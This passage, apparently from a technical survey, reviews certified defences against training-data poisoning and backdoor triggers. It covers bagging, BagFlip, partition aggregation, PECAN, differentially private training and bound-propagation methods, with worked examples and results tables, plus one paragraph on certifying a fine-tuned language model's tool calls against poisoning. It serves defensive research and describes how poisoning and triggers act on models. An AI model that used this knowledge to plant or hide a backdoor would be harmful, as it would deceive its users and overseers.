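A defender can also use bagging, which leaves most of the training data out of each model. Each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n in the training set, and the models vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves that the result of the vote doesn't change if an attacker poisons up to a certain number of training examples, however the attacker alters them.

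Suppose the attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training pictures and each model trains on 100 pictures. The chance that a model's training pictures include none of the altered ones is (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 85%. At worst, the other 15% of models switch from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by 31 percentage points. Any prediction with a larger lead is therefore safe. With 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test pictures against 100 poisoned examples, including deletions and insertions. The method of Wang and colleagues and an early method based on differential privacy certified none in the same setting, even on the easier MNIST 1/7.

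This certificate compares predictions for the same test picture before and after poisoning, so it does not cover an attacker who also changes the picture. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) applies it to backdoors by treating the triggered picture as the test picture. This gives the same kind of comparison as RAB but also covers changed labels. It shows that the poisoning did not cause any error on the triggered picture, but a model trained on clean data could still misclassify that picture.

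The certificate also allows for an attacker who poisons the dataset differently for each test picture, although a real attacker has to poison it once for all of them. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) solve an integer program to compute how many predictions a single poisoning attack can change. They also replace random sampling with a hash-based rule that limits how many models each example can influence.

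### BagFlip

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise and proves the full training guarantee defined in the last section, which covers poisoned data and a triggered input together. In its example, an attacker targets a malware detector by adding a harmless line of code to benign training programs, and later adds the same line to malware as the trigger.

BagFlip draws k training examples at random. It then randomly changes some of their features and labels, as well as some features of the test input. The attacker may alter up to r training examples, with at most s changes in each, and up to s features of the test input.

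The proof again assumes the worst possible learning algorithm. It sorts the possible outcomes of the sampling and noise by how much less likely they become under attack. Suppose three groups of outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10% without an attack, and 10%, 50% and 40% with one. If the correct label gets 95% of the votes without an attack, the worst case is that these votes come from all of the outcomes in the first two groups and half of those in the third. Under attack, these outcomes have a total probability of 10% + 50% + 20% = 80%, so the correct label still wins.

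The number of real outcomes grows exponentially, but Zhang and colleagues sorted them into a manageable number of groups. They tested their method, BagFlip, on image and malware datasets. It matched or beat earlier methods when the attacker changed only the training data, and beat them against backdoor attacks.

The four certificates differ in what they compare:

| Method | Prediction under attack | Reference prediction | Limit on the attacker |
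|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Poisoned data, triggered input | Clean data, clean input | Total number of changed pixels and labels |
| RAB | Trigger in training data, triggered input | No trigger in training data, same labels, triggered input | Total norm of the trigger over all training pictures |
| Bagging | Poisoned data, given input | Clean data, same input | Number of poisoned examples |
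| BagFlip | Poisoned data, triggered input | Clean data, clean input | Number of poisoned examples, and changes within each example and the test input |

### Four separate budgets

BagFlip works only with features that take a limited number of values. Its certificates against changed labels also require the features to have as many possible values as there are classes. Each new kind of noise or attacker used to need its own proof, but Rose and Oprea's framework builds these proofs from reusable parts.

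The attacker's four budgets limit the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features (at most ε_f), the changes to their labels, and the change to the test input (at most ε_te). The attacker can replace training examples but not add or remove any. The defender draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to its features and, if needed, its labels, and also adds noise to the test input. The certificate is based on the same comparison as BagFlip's.

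The proof uses an f-divergence to measure how far the attack can move the distribution of noisy data. The f-divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average of f(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from Q, where P/Q is the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under P and Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when P and Q are the same. Choosing f(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to any event. If the attack can move the noisy data by at most τ in total variation, no class can gain or lose more than a share τ of the votes, so the prediction cannot change if the top class leads by more than 2τ. Other choices of f can give tighter certificates, which are found by solving a small optimisation problem.

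To find τ for normal noise, the defender considers each possible number s of poisoned examples in a sample of size k, computes the largest distance for that s, and averages:

τ = Σ P(s) × [2Φ(dₛ/2) − 1], with dₛ = √(s × ε_f² + ε_te²)/σ.

P(s) is the probability that a sample contains s poisoned examples. Changing the noise or the attacker means replacing one part of this formula rather than deriving a new proof.

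An example shows why combining sampling and noise helps. Suppose 600 of 60,000 training pictures carry a trigger of norm 0.1, with their labels unchanged, and the test picture carries it too. With σ = 0.5 and samples of 100 pictures, each model trains on one poisoned picture on average. The formula gives τ of about 0.11, so a lead of 22 percentage points is enough to certify the prediction. With the same noise but no sampling, the triggers in the training data have a total norm of 2.4, and RAB would need more than 99.9999% of the votes. Bagging without noise can't certify any prediction here, because nearly two thirds of the models train on at least one poisoned picture.

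Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and also tested two-class versions of both. In the backdoor experiments on the MNIST sets, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a norm of 1, but could not change the labels. On MNIST 1/7, RAB certified almost nothing once the attacker poisoned more than 0.5% of the training data, whereas the new method still had a certified accuracy above 45% at 2%. That is still below the roughly 50% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

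Other experiments tested poisoning without a trigger:

- Limiting the change to each picture helped a lot on MNIST when the limit was a norm of 1. At a norm of 2, the results were nearly the same as for bagging with no limit.
- Normal noise was usually the best choice. Uniform and Laplace noise (which has heavier tails than normal noise) were competitive only when the budget was the sum of absolute pixel changes, and then only at some poisoning rates.
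- Noise on the labels improved on bagging only in the two-class problems. On MNIST 1/7, heavy noise on both pictures and labels extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training data. With ten classes, it did too much damage to learning.

The framework exactly reproduces the BagFlip certificates and, when the attacker only replaces examples, those of Jia and colleagues. With a small budget, it computes certificates faster than BagFlip. However, it still needs thousands of trained models, and Rose and Oprea say they do not understand the trade-off between sampling and noise very well.

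### Differentially private training

A defender can add the noise during training instead of to the data, as in differentially private training. Differential privacy was designed to prevent anyone from learning much about a single person's record from a trained model, so training must give similar results with or without any one record. This also limits what a poisoner can achieve.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a noisy version of ordinary gradient training. At each step it selects a random batch of examples, scales down each gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The scaling limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect.

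Let D and D′ be datasets that differ by the attacker's changes. The privacy guarantee states that, for any set of outcomes B,

P(B given D) ≤ e^λ × P(B given D′) + η,

where smaller values of λ and η mean stronger privacy (the literature writes ε and δ). If B is the event that a trained model outputs class A, the vote share of A after poisoning is at least e^(−λ)(p_A − η). For instance, p_A = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01 give at least 54%, so A still wins a vote between two classes.

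This guarantee covers changes to the training data only, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that differential privacy could not handle backdoors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* removes that limit by adding noise to the test input as well. It tracks the smallest η for every λ, rather than one pair of values, and then uses privacy accounting software to combine the guarantees for training and testing. The calculation uses one family of f-divergences, so it is closely related to the framework of Rose and Oprea. Unlike theirs, it covers attackers who add and remove training examples. It also works with fixed partitions of the training data, which the next section discusses.

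The experiments certified backdoor robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with eight to ten passes over the training data. The paper also found a mistake in an earlier certificate based on DP-SGD. That certificate did not account for the attacker's influence on each training step increasing with the number of poisoned examples.

The defender still has to train many models to estimate the vote shares. Longer training also weakens the certificate, because the poisoned examples can influence the weights again on each pass over the data.

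## Does splitting the training data limit a poisoner?

Splitting the training data limits a poisoner if the defender trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote, because each poisoned example can then change only one vote. The method adds no noise, and its guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. It does not stop a trigger in the test input, which reaches every model, but a defender can extend the guarantee to triggers by running an ordinary robustness verifier on each model.

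### One example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of k parts using a hash computed from that example alone. For images, the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k determines the part. If the assignment depended on other examples, inserting one image could move many others to different parts and change many of the models trained on those parts. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi sort each part before training and fix the random seed to ensure this.

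Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, and so only one model. The proof assumes that this gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may hash to a different part.

Suppose 51 models vote on a picture, with 33 votes for class A, 14 for class B and 4 for other classes. A leads B by 19. The most that a poisoned model can do is switch from A to B, which closes the gap by 2. After nine insertions A still wins by 24 votes to 23, but a tenth could make B the winner. In general, the prediction survives

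r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋

changes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here r is 9 in either case, which covers nine insertions or four altered examples. An attacker who knows the hash can aim poisoned examples at particular models, but the proof already allows for this.

In bagging, by contrast, the random samples overlap, so one poisoned example can reach many models.

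### A trigger reaches every model

In the example, a trigger that makes ten clean models switch from A to B wins the vote for B without any poisoning. Like bagging's certificate, this one compares predictions for the same test input. It therefore covers backdoors only if the trigger would fail against models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out. A defender can't assume this, because universal perturbations can fool models trained on clean data.

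*PECAN* covers triggers without adding noise. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), who also developed BagFlip, split the data as before and then run a verifier on each model for the given test input. If the verifier proves that no trigger in the stated class changes a model's label, that vote is certified, and only poisoning can change it. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every uncertified vote.

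Suppose the verifier certifies 27 of the 33 votes for A and none of the 4 votes for other classes. The trigger could move all ten uncertified votes to B, giving B 14 + 6 + 4 = 24 votes against A's 27. The gap is 3, so the prediction tolerates one insertion. If a tighter verifier certifies 31 of the votes for A, B can get at most 14 + 2 + 4 = 20. The gap is now 11, and the prediction tolerates five insertions.

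The data, the models and their votes are the same in both cases. Each newly certified vote for A adds one to A's guaranteed total and takes one from B's possible total, so the prediction can tolerate one more insertion. Better verification of single inputs can therefore strengthen the backdoor certificate directly. If the verifier certified all 51 votes, the prediction would tolerate nine insertions, as it did without a trigger.

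Zhang and colleagues give the general rule as

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋,

where N₁ is the number of certified votes for the winner, N₂ the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of uncertified votes for any class. If the expression inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate. If r is 0, no trigger can change the prediction by itself, but a trigger combined with one poisoned example might.

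With more than two classes, this rule can overstate the guarantee because the runner-up is not always the class an attacker can most easily make win. Suppose A has 10 certified votes, B has 5 uncertified votes and C has 4 certified votes. The rule compares A with B and gives r = 2. But a trigger could move B's five votes to C, and one poisoned example could switch a vote from A to C, so C would win 10 to 9. Applying the rule to every rival class and taking the smallest result avoids this error. The 51-model example is unaffected because its calculation already gives B every vote not certified for A.

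With this correction, PECAN provides the full training guarantee, as BagFlip does.

### PECAN against BagFlip

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training programs, each described by 2,351 features. For the comparison with BagFlip, they used small four-layer networks and a trigger that can change any one feature of the input. They used CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear relaxation, for both verification and certified training.

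PECAN had much higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and EMBER, with similar accuracy on clean inputs. BagFlip can randomise 20% of the pixels in MNIST pictures before accuracy falls too far, but only 5% of the features in CIFAR-10 and EMBER. The attacks covered were very small, however. An ensemble of 100 models can never tolerate more than 50 changes, or 25 altered pictures, which is 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

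The MNIST results were closer. With 3,000 models, PECAN was ahead until the attacker altered 0.63% of the training images. From 0.98% to 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some predictions and PECAN certified none. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to how the two methods count changes, since an altered image counts as two changes for PECAN but one for BagFlip.

PECAN takes a few seconds to compute certificates, whereas BagFlip first takes eight hours to prepare a lookup table for MNIST. Training 3,000 MNIST models for PECAN took 10.5 hours on one GPU. Tighter verification can take far longer. α,β-CROWN took 42 minutes to check one TinyImageNet image on 100 residual networks.

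### A backdoor attack on a malware detector

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against a published attack. The attacker altered 0.1% of the EMBER training programs, and later changed up to three features of each piece of malware to make it look harmless. The vote used 3,000 models. For the certified defences, the first column below counts only wrong answers that came with a certificate:

| Defence | Malware accepted as harmless | Malware detected | No certified answer |
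|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 33.6% | – |
| Isolation Forest (removes outliers from the training data) | 36.3% | 63.7% | – |
| CROWN-IBP on one model | 6.6% | 29.1% | 64.4% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 24.9% | 19.6% | 55.5% |
| PECAN | 1.2% | 21.4% | 77.4% |
| PECAN's vote without certificates | 25.5% | 74.5% | – |

PECAN rarely let malware through with a certified answer, but it gave no certified answer for more than three quarters of the samples. Altering 0.1% of the training set means altering 600 programs, which counts as 1,200 changes. A certified prediction then needs a lead of 2,400 among 3,000 votes, so at least 90% of the models must give the same certified answer. When Zhang and colleagues accepted the majority vote every time, a quarter of the malware got through, which was still better than any of the five empirical defences they tested.

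The errors of Deep Partition Aggregation show why the verifier is necessary. The share of malware it wrongly accepted with a certificate rose from 2.0% without triggers to 24.9% with them, even though the poisoning was within the certified limit. The certificates were still valid, so models trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes on these triggered programs, where the trigger worked as an ordinary adversarial example.

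Feature Partition Aggregation, an alternative to PECAN, gives each model a different subset of the features rather than of the examples. A trigger confined to a few fixed features then reaches only a few models. Against this attack, it accepted 0.7% of the malware and detected 34.3%, better than PECAN. When the attacker used three different triggers, it detected only 13.1%, while PECAN detected 27.0%. It also does not cover attackers who change labels or insert examples.

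### More models, less data for each

A vote among k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee needs many models. But each model then trains on fewer examples and becomes less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured both effects without triggers. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%:

| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
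|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On MNIST, a model can learn something useful from 20 images of digits, so splitting the data among more models strengthens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 weakens the guarantee, because the models agree less often.

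Splitting the training data reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% of test pictures correctly, compared with 35.9% for three networks and 18.3% for sixteen. Even when all sixteen networks agree, their vote tolerates at most eight changes to the training data.

Training many models does not have to take longer in total than training one, because each is trained on less data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi made the layers narrower as they added networks, and total training time fell from 5.3 hours for one network to 2.9 hours for sixteen. However, the time to classify the 50,000 test pictures rose from about 14 seconds to between 78 and 119 seconds.

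In practice, the vote often stops attacks beyond its certified limit, because a model usually needs more than one poisoned example to learn a trigger. Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 pictures with a one-pixel trigger. The attack succeeded on 67% of test pictures against one network and 0.35% against sixteen. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels was much easier to learn, and with 384 poisoned pictures it succeeded on more than 97% of test pictures against either defence.

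*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that, in general, no defence can do much better than splitting the data. If a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then under the conjecture a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data among N/n models would come within a constant factor of this limit if the learning algorithm uses its data as efficiently as possible. Improving the learner would then help more than improving the voting rule.

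### Later partition methods

Most improvements either give each model more to learn from or count the attacker's options more carefully. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* splits the data into smaller parts and combines copies of those parts into larger, overlapping training sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding this to PECAN. Run-off Election holds a second round of voting between the two leading classes.

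The shortage of data is worst for graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations, where often only a few items have labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that splitting the labels among 80 models reduced accuracy on one citation dataset from about 79% to about 40%. They had each model label more items and train on its most confident predictions, and they added predicted links between items. These changes considerably strengthened the guarantees against false labels and altered links, but the guarantees do not cover a separate trigger at test time.

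In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply partitioning to language models. Many changes to a generated sentence are harmless, so they calculate how many training examples an attacker must change to force a particular harmful output. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model to choose software tools, each on 100 examples. By vote, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to force a different valid tool call. Unless the copies ran in parallel, an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open problem for such models.

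For image classifiers, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines partitioning with randomised smoothing of the test input. As in PECAN, partitioning limits the effect of poisoning, and a second method defends against the trigger.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) questions whether so many models are necessary. It considers attackers who can change only labels, and calculates how many labels they must change to switch each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. If every model in the 51-model example needed five changed labels, switching ten votes would take 50, so the prediction would tolerate 49 instead of nine.

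On CIFAR-10, their method certified robustness to a median of 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. Under the older rule, 10 models could tolerate at most five changed labels. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, where each label's effect on a prediction is simple to compute. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use looser bounds on how far changed labels can move the weights during training.

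## Can poisoning be bounded through a whole training run?

Voting defences limit a poisoner by changing how the defender trains. The defender can instead train one network as usual and, during training, compute a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could have caused. If every network within those ranges gives a test picture the same label, no attack in the stated class could have changed that label. So far this works only for short training runs, very small changes to the data, or tiny models.

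### A range for every weight

Each step of ordinary training changes a weight θ to θ − αg. Here g is the gradient of the loss for that weight, averaged over a batch of examples, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose that θ lies between θ_L and θ_U before the step, and that g lies between g_L and g_U whatever the attacker does. The new range is then

[θ_L, θ_U] ← [θ_L − αg_U, θ_U − αg_L].

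Every range starts with zero width, because the attacker does not control the initial weights. The width after each step is the old width plus α times the width of the gradient's range, so the range never shrinks.

Take a model with one weight w that learns a number y from one training example, with the loss ½(w − y)². Its gradient is w − y. The honest value of y is 1, the attacker can shift it by up to 0.1, training starts at w = 0, and α is 0.5. After one step, w lies between 0.45 and 0.55. In the second step the gradient lies between 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65 and 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35, so the new lower bound is 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625 and the new upper bound is 0.55 + 0.325 = 0.875. The values that w can really take cover a smaller range:

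| Step | Real range of w | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.450 to 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.788 to 0.963 | 0.638 to 1.113 |
| 10 | 0.899 to 1.099 | −4.67 to 6.67 |

Each step moves w halfway towards y, which halves the effect of any earlier disturbance. The interval rule does not capture this because it treats w and its gradient as unrelated. Its lower bound of 0.625 comes from using 0.45 for w at the start of the step but 0.55 for w in the gradient. The real width of w's interval settles at 0.2, while the computed width grows by more than half at every step.

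*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) analyses this problem for convex losses, which have a single lowest point. The usual proof that training converges no longer holds once the range of the weights overlaps the range of possible optimal weights. In the example, this happens at the third step.

### Abstract Gradient Training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this method called Abstract Gradient Training. To find g_L and g_U, it passes each training example through the network using ranges instead of single numbers for both pixels and weights, then computes ranges for the gradients in the same way. It bounds the network's outputs with both interval arithmetic and a version of CROWN, and keeps the tighter result. With interval arithmetic alone, the method takes about four times as much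 computation as ordinary training.

The attacker may change up to n examples in each batch. The method assumes, for each weight separately, that the attacker picks the n examples that can move that weight furthest. The worst examples for one weight are rarely the worst for another, so no real attack makes all these changes at once.

If the attacker can replace examples with anything, one example could produce an arbitrarily large gradient, so the defender has to clip every gradient entry at a fixed limit.

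Larger batches give better guarantees because they dilute the poisoned examples, and shorter training helps because the ranges have less time to grow. The experiments therefore used large batches and few steps. A model of household electricity use trained for about 200 steps, with 10,000 readings in each batch. For MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues compressed each picture to 32 numbers and trained a linear classifier for three steps, each on the whole training set. Even so, the guarantees against flipped labels were limited, partly because interval bounds on the usual multi-class loss are loose.

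The most realistic experiment used retinal scans. The researchers trained a network to separate healthy scans from diseased ones, leaving out scans with drusen (deposits under the retina). They then fine-tuned its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen. This raised accuracy on drusen scans from about 50% to over 80%. If an attacker could mislabel 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in each batch, the guaranteed accuracy dropped back to that of the network before fine-tuning. If the attacker could instead change each pixel by up to 0.02, about 500 poisoned scans per batch were enough to cause the same drop.

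*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), a later and more general account, allows more precise sets than a separate range for each weight. A polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, can capture that two weights rise and fall together. A set described by a mixed-integer program can be tighter still, but both take more computation than separate ranges. The paper also suggests combining these bounds with voting, since they could sometimes show that a poisoned example leaves a model's vote unchanged.

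### Tighter bounds within each step

FullCert uses interval arithmetic throughout and lets the attacker change every training input slightly. Its networks, trained from scratch, reached 75% certified accuracy on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset of points in two interleaved half circles, when each coordinate could change by 0.001. They reached 60% on MNIST 1/7 when each pixel could change by 0.0001. Guessing would be right about half the time on either dataset. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

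*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) describes a tighter method by the same three researchers. For each training step, the method expresses the network's computation, the loss, the gradients and the update as one mixed-integer program. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each new weight. In the one-weight example, this would give the real range at every step. In larger networks the method still loses some precision, because it passes only a separate range for each weight to the next step and discards information about how the weights depend on one another.

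The paper uses a small network to show how much a single pass can tighten the bounds. Two inputs each range from 0 to 2, one unit computes their sum, another computes the ReLU of their difference, and the output is the second unit minus the first. Interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. But the difference of two nonnegative inputs can't exceed their sum, so the true maximum is 0, which the solver finds.

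The three methods certified these shares of test points on Two-Moons:

| Largest change to each coordinate | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The tighter bounds matter only for the largest change. The comparison with Abstract Gradient Training is fair because Lorenz and colleagues retrained it with the same network size and attacker. The FullCert figures probably understate its performance, because they come from its own paper, where the training set was larger and the certificate also had to cover changes to the test point.

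The extra precision takes far more computation. On a two-layer network with only 102 parameters, MIBP-Cert needed 19 seconds for each pass through 100 training points at the smallest change, whereas the other two needed 0.04 seconds or less. At the largest change, MIBP-Cert's time per pass rose from 4.8 seconds with 102 parameters to 27.7 seconds with 152.

MIBP-Cert can also describe errors that no norm ball captures. In a health survey of adults over 50, some people had not answered the questions about mental health. Lorenz and colleagues proved that 98.6% of the model's test predictions would stay the same whatever valid answers were filled in. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, but the missing answers could not account for most of its errors.

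### Which certificates cover a trigger?

A bound on the weights covers poisoning. To cover a backdoor, the verifier must also let the test input vary when it checks the final networks. The experiments differ in whether they do this:

| | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it relaxes | Every operation | Every operation | Only the link between steps |
| Examples the attacker can change | Up to n per batch | All | All |
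| Changes allowed | Small or arbitrary; inputs and labels | Small changes to inputs | Small changes to inputs, or rules such as "any valid answer" |
| Training steps | 3 on MNIST, about 200 on electricity data | Up to 1,000 on Two-Moons | About 5 to 10 on Two-Moons |
| Trigger at test time | Only in one retinal-scan experiment | Yes | No |

In the retinal-scan backdoor experiment, the attacker could change the test scan by as much as each poisoned training scan. Even without poisoning, certified accuracy fell below 50% at a change of 0.009 per pixel, just over two brightness steps, so the weak point was the network's ordinary robustness to altered inputs. Sosnin and colleagues note that a tighter verifier at test time would improve the result.

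Both sets of backdoor certificates assume that the attacker can choose a new trigger for each input, so they are conservative for a fixed trigger. They also cover only triggers that change no pixel by more than a small amount. Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, which limits the number of changed features instead of the size of each change. Each method gave useful guarantees against the kind of attack it was designed for and poor ones against the other kind. The bright pixel in the BadNets experiments is a large change to a single feature, which BagFlip is designed to handle.

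### The exact answer for a small model

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid relaxation between steps by putting the whole problem into one mixed-integer quadratic program:

1. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 if not. At most n of these can be 1. Further variables hold the changed inputs and labels.
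2. Each weight has a separate variable for every training step. Equations link these variables through the network's outputs, the gradients and the updates. Many equations multiply two unknowns, such as a weight and an input, which makes the program quadratic.
3. Each test example has a variable for its predicted label, and the solver maximises the number of wrong predictions.

The solver uses branch-and-bound, which bounds the answer from above and below. Any solution it finds is a poisoning attack that the researchers could carry out. Any upper bound it proves on the number of errors is a valid certificate, even if the solver runs out of time. The result is exact when the best attack found causes as many errors as the upper bound allows.

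All the experiments used a single linear layer, so they had no hidden units:

| Dataset | Input features | Training examples | Test examples | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two kinds of flower) | 4 | 80 | 20 | Replace 8 examples with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes (predicting disease progression) | 10 | 320 | 89 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons (two half circles) | 9, computed from 2 | 100 | 40 | Flip labels |

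Each run had eight processor threads and a one-hour limit. On Halfmoons, the solver proved the exact answer in that time only when the attacker could flip five labels or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. The researchers' search procedure, which retrains the model on many candidate attacks at once, can try every combination for up to about four flips. For label flipping on this dataset, the exact method therefore handles only about one more flip than trying every combination. It has a clearer advantage when the attacker can choose from a continuous range of values, because no search can try them all.

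The relaxed methods, including Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert, certified 0% of test predictions in all of these settings, even where the exact method could certify some. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. A single poisoned example has a large influence in a batch of 20, as on Iris, whereas the earlier experiments with Abstract Gradient Training used batches of thousands. The result does not show how loose the relaxed bounds are for large batches, where nobody can compute the exact answer.

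On the diabetes data, the optimal attack raised the training loss by making the weights swing back and forth from step to step, so that the model never converged.

A backdoor certificate would need one more set of variables to represent the changes to the test inputs. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues describe this extension but do not test it. Because all the test inputs are in the same program, adding the same unknown trigger to every input would represent a shared trigger exactly and avoid the pessimism of sample-wise certificates.

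Faster solvers may not extend the exact method much further. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that measuring robustness to an attacker who can only change labels is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. The paper instead computes lower and upper bounds on robustness, and does so efficiently for many public datasets.

### One seed, one certificate

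All the methods so far assume that the initial weights and the order of the training examples are the same with and without the attack. A poisoned example must also take the same place in the same batch as the example it replaces. The certificate therefore holds for one random seed and does not cover a network retrained with another.

The proof allows for an attacker who knows the seed, so the seed does not have to be secret. But the attacker must not be able to influence it, for instance by adding an example that shifts all the later ones into different batches. Sosnin and colleagues write that their framework could drop these assumptions, but that doing so would require more computation and weaken the guarantees.

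### Very wide networks

Training is difficult to analyse because the gradients change as the weights move. In a very wide network each weight moves very little, and the network's behaviour during training depends almost entirely on a fixed table of numbers, the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the entry in this table is

Q(x, x′) = the average over random initial weights of Σₖ (∂f(x)/∂θₖ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₖ),

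where f is the network's output and θₖ its k-th weight. The entry measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use this to replace training with a simpler problem. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classical method that scores an input x by

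Σᵢ yᵢaᵢQ(xᵢ, x).

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, either 1 or −1, and aᵢ is a coefficient between 0 and a fixed limit C. The sign of the score gives the class. Training only needs to find the coefficients. Simple conditions identify the best ones, so the verifier does not have to follow the training steps.

These conditions can be written as a mixed-integer linear program with two binary variables for each labelled example. The attacker's changes to the inputs appear as ranges for the entries of Q. The program relaxes the products of coefficients and entries using the endpoints of those ranges. If the program's minimum score still has the right sign, the prediction is certified. To cover a trigger, the verifier widens the ranges of the entries that involve the test input.

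The method suits data with few labeled examples, because the number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of labeled examples. In one experiment on a citation network, 20 papers had labels and 1,215 did not, so the program needed only 40 of these variables. The full MNIST training set would need 120,000.

Gosch and colleagues tested four kinds of attacker, two of which could also change the test input. They certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change every labelled paper. A method that allows arbitrary changes could certify none in that case. In most of the backdoor tests, networks that used the citation links had higher certified accuracy than a plain network that ignored them. The certificates came close to the limits set by real attacks when the changes were small, but the gap was wider for larger changes.

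The method is exact if the attacker can change only labels. Labels do not affect Q, so the program needs no ranges for Q's entries and can represent the remaining products without error. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) develops this version, which also gives a collective certificate for many test predictions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues apply the same idea to votes among several models, as described in the last section. These label certificates do not cover triggers.

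### When the guarantee transfers to a real network

A real network has finite width, so its outputs differ from those of the support vector machine. If the narrowest layer has h units, then with high probability the difference is at most a constant times (ln h)/√h. The certificate also holds for the network when the lowest score in the program is further from zero than this difference.

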